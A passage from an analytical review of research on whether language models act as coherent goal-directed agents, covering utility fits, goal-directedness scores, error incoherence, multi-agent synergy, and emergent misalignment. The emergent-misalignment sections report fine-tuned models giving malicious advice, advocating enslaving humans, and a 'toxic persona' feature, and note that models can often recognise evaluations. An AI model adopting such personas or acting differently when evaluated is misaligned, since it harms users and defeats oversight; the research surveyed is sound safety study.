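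Larger models also came closer to treating a lottery as worth the average utility of its prizes, even when the question gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. Larger models also valued intermediate states more in line with the outcomes those states were likely to lead to. This effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

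The models in this study are now old, but the basic result has held up on newer ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, with separate lists of religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back, and no model fell below 88.9% on any list. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 93.6%, so larger models may not do much better on lists like these. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others on choices between options with two attributes. It also broadly supports treating models as agents with stable preferences.

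These are the best results so far for expected utility theory as a description of language models. They support the coherence argument less strongly, because the published methods don't mention anyone running a money pump on these models during training. A simpler explanation is that larger models have learned a more accurate picture of what people tend to prefer, and that this picture is mostly transitive. Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' utilities become more alike as the models grow, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. The preferences also seem easy to replace. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that a little further training gave an open model whatever risk tolerance the researchers chose.

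The results also don't show that the preferences are complete in Thornley's sense. Someone with a preferential gap can still answer when told to say "A" or "B", so decisiveness is weak evidence of completeness, though Mazeika and colleagues treat it as a sign of it. To find a gap, an experimenter would have to add a small bonus to one option and check whether the choice shifts. Finding a committee with vetoes would require offering the model swaps and varying which option it starts with.

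### From stated preferences to action

A utility function should also predict what a model does when it isn't choosing between two given options. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and compared the answers with the model's own ranking. The share of answers that matched the top-ranked option rose with model size and passed 60% in the largest models. That is well above chance for a long list, but the ranking still failed to predict many answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments, and its subtitle refers to "a utility-behavior gap".

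Another of Mazeika and colleagues' findings, about how models value delayed payments, fits rather badly with the idea of a single agent with fixed goals. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a *hyperbolic* curve, in which the value of a payment falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and larger models fit such a curve better. People discount in much the same way, which makes their preferences inconsistent over time. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.1n, where n is the number of months it has to wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, which is worth only $982 to it. But it prefers $1,080 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, because these are worth $470 and $455, and after twelve months have passed it will prefer the $1,000 instead.

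Maya would behave this way if the part of her that wants the shop made her plans and the part that wants a holiday spent her money. The result fits Ngo's picture but hardly proves it. The experiment measured answers given at one moment and didn't show a model reversing a plan. A model that imitates people would also pick up their impatience, which could explain the result.

### Do the preferences survive rewording?

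In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes don't affect the meaning of a question, but they often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the human populations of different countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

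They found similar shifts when models compared pairs of cover letters written to express contrasting cultural values. Asking for reasons first and then a rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. So did telling the model that it was a job applicant or a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

Khan and colleagues' most direct challenge is to a result from *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues had estimated how GPT-4o values N lives in a given country by fitting the curve U(N) = a ln N + b, and concluded that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same eleven countries. The model again ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included that option.

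Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking was largely a product of the forced choice. That may be right, but a model trained to give inoffensive answers would also pick the neutral option whenever it could, and Mazeika and colleagues had already remarked that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked directly. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings and didn't estimate exchange rates. A more informative test would keep the neutral option and make the numbers unequal. If the exchange rate is real, GPT-4o should save one person in Japan over five in the United States even with the neutral option available. If it saves the five, the ranking only broke ties.

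This dispute concerns what one model values, and leaves open whether larger models have more consistent preferences. The two papers' findings on that question are more compatible than they seem. Mazeika and colleagues average a model's answers over both orders of each pair of options, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. The averages can therefore form a neat ranking even when individual answers depend on the layout of the question. The average is the right measure of whether a model has a tendency, but a company that asks a model to sort job applications gets individual answers to questions in one particular layout.

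Even a model's average answers may not be stable from one week to the next. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) gave GPT-4o a trolley dilemma in which "yes" means sacrificing one person to save more. With the same prompt and the same version of the model, the share of "yes" answers was 30% at first and 14% nine days later. The paper suggests that unseen changes to OpenAI's servers may cause such differences. If so, some apparent changes in a model's judgments come from the servers that run it.

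### Effort towards a given goal

Preferences between imaginary outcomes don't show whether a model works hard at the task in front of it. MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy measure isn't much help with this either, because a model that can't do a task and one that doesn't bother both look undirected. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model with itself:

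GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the best result the model's abilities would allow. The researchers estimate R_c by testing each ability separately and simulating the result if the model used them all fully.

In one task, a model has to stack two blocks into the tallest possible tower. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. One measurement of a 10 cm block is off by about 1 cm, while the average of 25 is off by about 0.2 cm. If there are four blocks, two picked at random make a 15 cm tower on average, and the two tallest make a 17 cm tower on average. Suppose a model measures well enough on its own to reach 16.8 cm but builds towers of only 16.2 cm. Its towers beat the random ones by 1.2 cm when they could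 have beaten them by 1.8 cm, so its score is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures less accurately and could reach only 16.2 cm scores 1 if it builds towers of that height.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models took many measurements when the whole task was to estimate the height of a block, but all eight took significantly fewer when measuring was the first step towards building something. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

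The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across four tasks, and in a similar order for how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Goal-directedness therefore looks like a trait of the model rather than an effect of one particular task. It is also partly separate from ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than the other models when it also had to work out the arrangement.

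An expected utility maximizer might stop measuring early if it also prefers to spend less effort. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which could produce that preference. We could equally describe the model as a coalition of goals in which "be quick" outweighs "be accurate". Active inference, at least in its simple form, explains the behavior less well, since an agent that values information for its own sake should measure too often, not too seldom. A defender could reply that the model most strongly predicts that its answers will be short, and so stops early.

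This result probably needs replicating more than any other in this section. Everitt and colleagues queried the models in March and April 2025, and they left out reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies. Reasoning models have since become the standard choice for long tasks.

### Looking inside a model that navigates

Observers who study only an agent's behaviour can mistake its false beliefs about its surroundings for a lack of interest in the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with *probes*, small classifiers that learn to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. It studies one model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, as it moves step by step through grids written as text.

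The model made the best possible move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

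Arghal and colleagues guess that the instruction in the prompt competes with something the model learned in training, where keys in games usually mean progress. That sounds like a small conflict between subagents, but it could also be a habit, like walking to the old office after a move. An experimenter could tell these apart by making the key harder to reach. A subagent that wants keys should give up when reaching them becomes too hard, while a habit should persist anyway.

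The probes recovered a rough map. On 11 by 11 grids, the better probe identified about 76% of the squares correctly, and its estimates of the model's position and the goal were typically within two squares of the correct ones. The probes also recovered part of the model's plan. They predicted its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases from activity recorded just before it started to reason, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After the model had finished reasoning, the probes predicted its next move more accurately (66%, up from 42% before), but they were less accurate on the map and on plans of five moves or more.

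On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the map the probe decoded. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But the 58% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because some mistaken moves would be correct on an inaccurate map by chance. If the goal is up and to the right on an open grid, for example, two of the four moves are correct, so a mistaken move has a fair chance of matching. The decoded map also predicted the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did, at 83% against 87%.

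The map fits Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models but, like the theorem, it doesn't establish what the agent wants. The researchers also didn't show that the model uses what the probes found. Overwriting the model's activity in a single layer had no effect on its moves. They could change the moves only by overwriting every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

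If capable models resemble single agents with goals, their failures should have a pattern, because an agent with the wrong goal goes wrong in the same direction each time. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, suspects the opposite. In his *hot mess theory*, more intelligent entities behave less coherently, and a single goal describes them less well. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, tested this by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

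error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

Suppose three models each write the same program many times, and four automatic tests check every attempt. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). The table shows each model's averages for these three quantities over the four tests.

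| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same test and passes the rest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Passes each test 75% of the time | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 75% |
| Passes each test 90% of the time | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The top two models fail equally often, but only the top one fails predictably. Error-incoherence here is how often, on average, a model passes the same test on other attempts, given a randomly chosen failure. A higher value doesn't always mean more variable results. The bottom model performs better than the one above it and its results vary less, but its error-incoherence is higher because its bias has fallen proportionally more than its variance.

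For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues measure both parts of the error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the "average answer" is the equally weighted logarithmic pool of all the model's attempts. If there is only one wrong answer, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% on one attempt and 50% on another, the pool gives it 75%. The total error of 0.40 nats consists of 0.29 for the pool's error and 0.11 for the distance between the pool and the attempts. So we can treat repeated attempts as members of a group and measure how much of the error comes from the group's pooled answer and how much from disagreement among its members.

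The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance.

The pattern also appeared among attempts at the same question, so it can't be explained only by the fact that hard questions often lead to longer reasoning. When the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, accuracy was similar in both, but the longer half was much less consistent. However, setting a larger reasoning budget slightly *reduced* error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The results therefore don't show that thinking for longer makes a model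 erratic, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong.

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. The remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the latter trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. The training method may partly explain this, since the networks learned to copy single steps and were not trained to recover from their own mistakes.

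In a survey by Sohl-Dickstein, one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. This is the only evidence in the paper that covers several levels of composition, and it's weak, because people may know more about the inconsistencies of a famous person or a large company than those of an insect.

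Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will often look like industrial accidents and less often like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are decent evidence that failures will often look like accidents, but it is harder to show with tasks of this kind that the pursuit of wrong goals will be less common. They believe that none of their tasks rewarded the wrong thing, so the models had little reason to go wrong systematically. People who worry about wrong goals are concerned with cases where developers do reward the wrong thing, and in those cases Hägele and colleagues expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink.

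The results fit expected utility theory fairly well, since larger models made fewer errors overall. A coalition of subagents that take turns controlling a model would produce varied answers, but so would ordinary randomness in how the model picks its next word. If subagents were responsible, the answers should fall into clusters that each suit one goal, and we can't tell whether they do from the size of the variance.

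Averaging several attempts reliably reduces incoherence. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, while bias stayed the same. For the model that passes each test 75% of the time, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.1875 to 0.047 and error-incoherence from 75% to 43%. A group can therefore be more coherent than any of its members. But it keeps whatever bias they share, and, as Hägele and colleagues point out, a model that acts in the world usually can't try again.

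### Leventov's predictions

Leventov's essay is unusual because he used active inference and Levin's biology to make predictions about AI several years before most of these measurements. He set no deadlines, though he wrote that one development would come "soon".

| Prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models will begin to speak as themselves, and not just imitate dialogues from their training text, without explicit training to do so | They do speak as themselves, but developers train them to | Untested |
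| Models may become curious and ask about ambiguous requests | Studies from 2023 to 2025 that Everitt and colleagues cite found that models failed to ask | Not borne out in those models |
| Models will develop an internal feature for surprising prompts, and answer such prompts more randomly | The experiments above varied difficulty, not surprise | Open |
| Chat models are unlikely to distinguish training from deployment | Researchers report that models can often recognize an evaluation | Doubtful |
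| Text generators, classifiers and critics will soon form whole ecosystems of services | Developers now routinely combine them | Correct |
| Agents tend to become more predictable to themselves | Leventov would accept almost any design as an example | Can't fail |

The score for telling training from deployment relies on a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, cited in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), whose title states that language models "often know when they are being evaluated". Evaluation isn't the same as training, so Leventov could still be right about the narrower claim about training. He argued that training text includes conversations with earlier versions of the same model, which look just like real use. But a model that can spot an evaluation is evidently detecting some difference between real use and imitations of it.

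The prediction about ecosystems does little to support the theory behind it, because anyone who expected companies to sell useful combinations of software would have predicted the same thing. He derived the prediction from the idea that systems become easier to predict when similar systems surround them, but he also noted that language models were already writing prompts for image generators.

His claim about self-prediction has the same weakness as the free energy principle. He imagines an advanced AI rebuilding itself out of separate modules that check one another, but allows that it might instead become one gigantic network or abandon neural networks. Whichever happens, he thinks the explanation should be that the change made the system more predictable to itself. Hägele and colleagues measured only how predictable a model is to us, which he distinguishes from how predictable its world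 is to the model, so their results may not count against him.

The curiosity test is the most promising of these. Leventov proposes removing every dialogue in which someone points out an ambiguity from the training text, then giving the model an ambiguous request. If the model still asked for clarification, he would count that as evidence for active inference, though weaker evidence if the habit appeared only after training on human feedback. But an expected utility maximizer whose goal was to give a good answer would also ask, because the reply would help. The test would favour active inference only if the model asked questions whose answers it could never use, as Maya did when she sold only rye in a town she would never visit again.

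## Parts inside models and groups of models

We can split any model's outputs into subagents in infinitely many ways, as Lee and colleagues proved, so outputs alone can't reveal which subagents a model has, if any. Ngo wants to look for them inside neural networks. His plan has four steps:

1. Describe agents mathematically in terms of the interactions between their subagents.
2. Search a network's weights and internal activity for the interactions that the theory predicts.
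3. Work out what each subagent does, and so map what motivates the network.
4. Monitor the subagents while the network runs, to detect lies and unusual behaviour.

The second step imitates how Collin Burns and colleagues searched for beliefs inside language models in 2022. They looked for a quantity that behaves like a probability, in that its values for a statement and that statement's negation add up to one.

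Ngo suggests that the top-level subagents might explain 80% of the variance in a model's choices, and that the subagents inside them might explain 80% of the rest. Two levels would then explain 96%, and three would explain 99.2%. But a few well-chosen numbers can often summarize most of the variance in a large data set without representing anything that has goals. To show that the subagents are real, a map of them would have to predict more than an equally simple summary that doesn't mention agents.

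One reader expects present networks to be "kludgy messes" without a neat structure of subagents. Another replied that if networks develop this structure as they become more capable, today's models should already contain traces of it distinguishable from noise. Neither can test this yet, because Ngo is still working on the first step. He also concedes that monitoring would miss cases where low-level subagents combine in surprising ways. Researchers who study the *personas* of language models (the characters models can adopt) have started searching without a theory.

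### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and argued for enslaving humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared when they trained a reasoning model using only a score for each answer, with wrong answers scoring higher. A score contains very little information about how to be malicious,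 so the researchers suspect that training draws on something already in the model. Some of the resulting models mentioned playing a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

To find the cause, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few *features* from a catalogue of 2.1 million. Many features correspond to a recognizable topic or tone. The researchers picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then *steered* the model with each one, adding a multiple of that feature to the model's activity while it wrote, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and steering away from it made the misaligned versions behave better. Further training on 200 harmless examples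 was also enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this on four smaller open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security made between 17% and 35% of replies misaligned, while steering one model with a single feature made as many as 62% misaligned. In the three models where they compared ways of choosing features, the choice affected the result. Features picked at random from those that had shifted most made at most 0.2% of replies misaligned on average, compared with 2% to 5% for features picked by meaning.

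### One villain or several?

The three strongest features in one of Vetter and colleagues' models led to three different kinds of reply: dreams of world domination, strict rules about how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilization. This is evidence against a single hidden villain, which we would expect to cause the same kind of misbehaviour everywhere. The features that caused the most misalignment also weren't always the best ones to suppress. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment is uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicts how badly it will answer that question afterwards.

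*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models can give misaligned replies at the same rate but be misaligned in entirely different ways. For example, a fifth of one model's replies might give dangerous medical advice, while a fifth of the other's talk about seizing power. Together, these results favour the view that misalignment involves several overlapping tendencies rather than a single Waluigi persona.

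Another method starts from a trait instead of a catalogue. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes *persona vectors*, which researchers can compute from a description of a trait in ordinary language. A persona vector is the difference between the model's average activity in replies that show the trait and its average activity in replies that don't. Researchers can add the vector to the model's activity to strengthen the trait, subtract it to weaken the trait, or use it to measure how strongly the trait is present. They can also combine vectors for several traits.

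Adding a vector at the very end of a network has much the same effect as raising a member's weight in a logarithmic pool. But researchers usually add steering vectors in the middle of a network, so the later layers can change the effect in complicated ways.

Steering shows that a feature causes behaviour, so the feature is more than a convenient description. It doesn't show that the feature has goals, since turning a thermostat's dial also causes behaviour and the dial has no goals. Suppose the chatbot of Maya's company has a rude component. If that component is a subagent that wants customers to leave, it should change tactics when circumstances change, for example by flattering customers who enjoy rudeness and can't stand flattery, whereas a mere style would stay rude. The persona experiments mostly used single questions, so they couldn't reveal a change of tactics.

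### Bringing out a trait to keep it from spreading

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that developers can limit a bad trait by asking for it during training. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would learn both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

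The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. The researchers trained models on insecure code, cheating at tasks, or odd tastes such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, which can each make a model broadly malicious. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples made the models much less malicious once the instruction was removed. With insecure code, a longer instruction describing the model's habit of making subtle coding errors also worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention the errors did not.

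Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the training examples less surprising. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time by default and 95% of the time when told to. Training raises the probability of the answers in the examples, and in the simplest case the push is proportional to the probability the model still gives to other answers. That probability is 99% without the instruction and 5% with it, so the instruction makes the push towards Spanish about twenty times weaker.

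Inoculation sounds like Lee and colleagues' advice to bring out Waluigi and then suppress it, but it has no step that suppresses the trait. The training examples still display the trait, and the instruction only keeps it from spreading to other situations. Tan and colleagues also compared inoculation with ordinary training on the same bad examples, whereas Lee and colleagues compared their strategy with strengthening Luigi. Inoculation's success therefore doesn't confirm Lee and colleagues' theorem.

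Steering is a closer match, because it subtracts a harmful direction. Vetter and colleagues cut misaligned replies to about 1% in one model by steering away from the feature for dreams of world domination. But strengthening safety-related features, which the bad training had weakened, worked about as well. This fits the objection that developers need a new direction related to harm, but not necessarily a harmful one. A fair test of the theorem would allow both strategies the same total change in the model's behaviour, including the change needed to bring Waluigi out, and then count the harmful replies from each.

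An inoculated trait doesn't disappear. Tan and colleagues could bring the malice back fairly easily with other instructions, including an instruction about writing code, which they hadn't used in training. The simpler explanation is that the model has learned to show the trait mainly in certain contexts, rather than that it contains a hidden Waluigi. Inoculation works in much the same way on speaking Spanish and writing in capital letters, and hardly anyone would call a habit of writing in capitals a subagent.

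### Voices in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write long notes before they answer, which often read like an argument. For *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) had six models solve 8,262 problems. Another language model then judged how often the notes contained questions followed by answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between perspectives, and reconciliations.

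DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are built on the same base model, but only R1 has had reasoning training. On the same problems, and after adjusting for length, R1's notes were about 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. The judge also tried to identify separate voices. In the notes on one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions and another who recalled similar reactions.

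To check the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It attributed 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four, so it can separate voices that really belong to different people. But we need to know whether it would also find several voices in the notes of one person thinking aloud, which the researchers didn't test here.

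The conversational style seems to help. Kim and colleagues steered a smaller model with a feature for surprise, which is active on words like "Oh!". They tested the model on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27% to 55%. A randomly chosen conversational feature also raised accuracy, but by much less.

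In another experiment, a small model trained on the same game and was rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. Its output came to include more self-questioning and disagreement, but it hardly improved at reconciling different ideas. Models first trained on written dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues. After 40 steps of training, one model reached 38% accuracy when it had started with dialogues and 28% when it had started with monologues.

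But a model that writes "Oh!" may do better because it then checks its work. Steering did make the model check its answers more, and Kim and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar habits, based on a statistical analysis. The true share could be larger, since a judge's counts measure those habits imperfectly. Kim and colleagues conclude that the conversation is more than style, but take no side on whether it is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion.

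The voices look more like one writer using dialogue to think than like Ngo's subagents. They share the same notes, and training rewards them all for the same answer, so they have no separate goals to bargain over. To test this, a researcher could rewrite half-finished notes as a plain monologue, keeping every step, and let the model continue. If the model did just as well, the voices were a style of writing. If the sceptic were a subagent, we should find it in the notes on many different problems, recognize it by its own internal activity, and be able to silence it without affecting the other voices.

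### Measuring what a group adds

The same doubt arises about groups of models. Christoph Riedl, who studies collective intelligence, tests whether a group is more than a collection by measuring what its members reveal together that none reveals alone. He uses *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another.

Suppose that on some days, two bakeries each toss a fair coin to decide between baking rye and white bread. If they bake different kinds, a van swaps half of each bakery's loaves. On other days, head office tosses one coin and orders both bakeries to bake the same kind.

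| What we want to predict | Bits from bakery A | Bits from bakery B | Bits from both | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which loaf A bakes, with separate coins | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to A |
| Which loaf head office ordered | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| Whether the van runs, with separate coins | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

Knowing that bakery A made rye doesn't help us predict the van at all, but knowing both loaves settles it. In general, the information that two sources X₁ and X₂ give about a target Y has four parts:

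I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

The redundant part and the part unique to X₁ add up to I(X₁; Y), and likewise for X₂. That makes three equations with four unknowns, so we also need a definition of redundancy. A common choice is the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y), which gives the answers in the table.

However, this definition can find synergy where there is none. Suppose two bakeries chose their first loaves independently, each repeats its loaf every day, and we want to predict tomorrow's pair. Each bakery gives us 1 bit, and together they give 2. The formula counts 1 bit as redundant and therefore 1 bit as synergistic, although the bakeries are independent. One of Riedl's measures also tries to predict the joint future of two agents. He compares his results with shuffled data, including a version that keeps each agent's habits but breaks the timing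 between agents. These comparisons are essential because the shuffled data should contain the same false synergy.

### Riedl's guessing game

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game. Each agent named a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't talk to each other, didn't know how many others there were, and learned only whether the sum was too high or too low.

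Suppose ten agents each guess a number, and the guesses must add up to 63. If they all guess 6, the sum is 60, which is too low, and if they all then switch to 7, it is 70, which is too high. Agents who all follow the same strategy can swing back and forth like this forever. They succeed if, for example, seven stay at 6 and three move to 7.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. One contained only the rules, another also gave each agent a character with a name, job and personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. His main test of the whole group is

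S = I(V_now; V_next) − Σ I(X_k,now; V_next)

where V is the group's error and X_k is agent k's guess, adjusted for the target. S is positive if the group's present error predicts its next error better than all the separate predictions from its members added together. The test is strict when the agents are alike, because it subtracts information that all ten share ten times.

| | Rules only | Characters | Characters who think about others |
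|---|---|---|---|
| S above zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three agents' guesses help predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |
| Lasting differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

The positive values of S are weaker evidence than they look, because only about 3.5% of the individual groups passed the test at the 5% level, and about 5% should pass by chance. The result becomes significant only when Riedl combines hundreds of groups. The combined result suggests that such groups have a little collective structure on average, but it doesn't show which ones do.

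The instruction to think about others clearly changed how the agents coordinated. But three agents together predicted the next error no better than the best pair among them, so Riedl attributes the stability to pairs of agents aligning with each other. The instruction didn't significantly change how often groups found the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this as a need for both shared aims and different roles.

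Three other capable models gave broadly similar results, while the small Llama 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Agents running on Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck reasoning about how to coordinate. Riedl stresses that these results come from one task, which suits the measure unusually well.

### Synergy without a goal

Synergy is not enough to make a group an agent. When Anna and Ben each toss a coin in matching pennies, neither coin alone gives any information about who wins, but the two together determine the winner. The pair therefore has a full bit of synergy, yet it has no intent in the toy model of collective intent. Riedl himself says that synergy is a property of how parts relate to a whole, and that it also occurs in very simple systems.

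A better test would be to let groups play many rounds, then break some of them up and form new groups from their members. If intact groups solve new targets faster than equally experienced agents in new groups, the group has learned something that its members didn't take with them. To test whether the group also has a goal, an experimenter could secretly fix one agent's guess at a bad number. The others would probably compensate eventually, but this would be weak evidence of a goal, since a thermostat also corrects for "too high" or "too low" feedback. It would be stronger evidence if the group reassigned that agent's role to a particular member, because ascribing the goal to the group would then predict something that the feedback alone doesn't.

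### The same measure inside a model

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose the same standard for parts of a network, groups of agents, and people working with AI. They call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Because Riedl is following up his own experiment, the paper is not an independent check of it.

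Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues studied *attention heads*, the components that determine which earlier words a language model draws on. Pairs of heads in the middle layers showed more synergy, while those in the early and late layers showed more redundancy. This pattern appeared in several families of models but not in untrained networks. Removing synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones, so the measure identifies parts that matter. However, working well with other heads isn't enough to make a head a subagent. It would also need a goal that explains its behavior better than its function in the network does, and nothing in these results suggests that it has one.

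Riedl and Rosas argue that identical parts can supply only redundant information, so a system needs parts that differ. This resembles Lee and colleagues' result that slightly altered copies of an agent can't all gain from forming a group. Each of Riedl's groups with only the rules began as ten copies of one model with the same prompt. Random variation in their answers made the copies differ for a while, and assigning characters made the differences last.

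Riedl and Rosas also suggest that as systems become more capable, limited resources push them from redundancy towards synergy. The gap between Llama 8B and the larger models fits this, but there are too few models to establish a trend. Synergistic information is also less robust than redundant information, because it can vanish when a single part fails. If the van's schedule depends on both bakeries, for example, losing contact with one makes the schedule unpredictable.

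This measure of synergy is closer to scale-free than most, since the same formula applies to attention heads and to whole agents. But it gives no way to derive the synergy between agents from the synergy inside them. Ten copies of a model whose attention heads work together perfectly could still fail to coordinate with each other, all guessing 6 and then all guessing 7.
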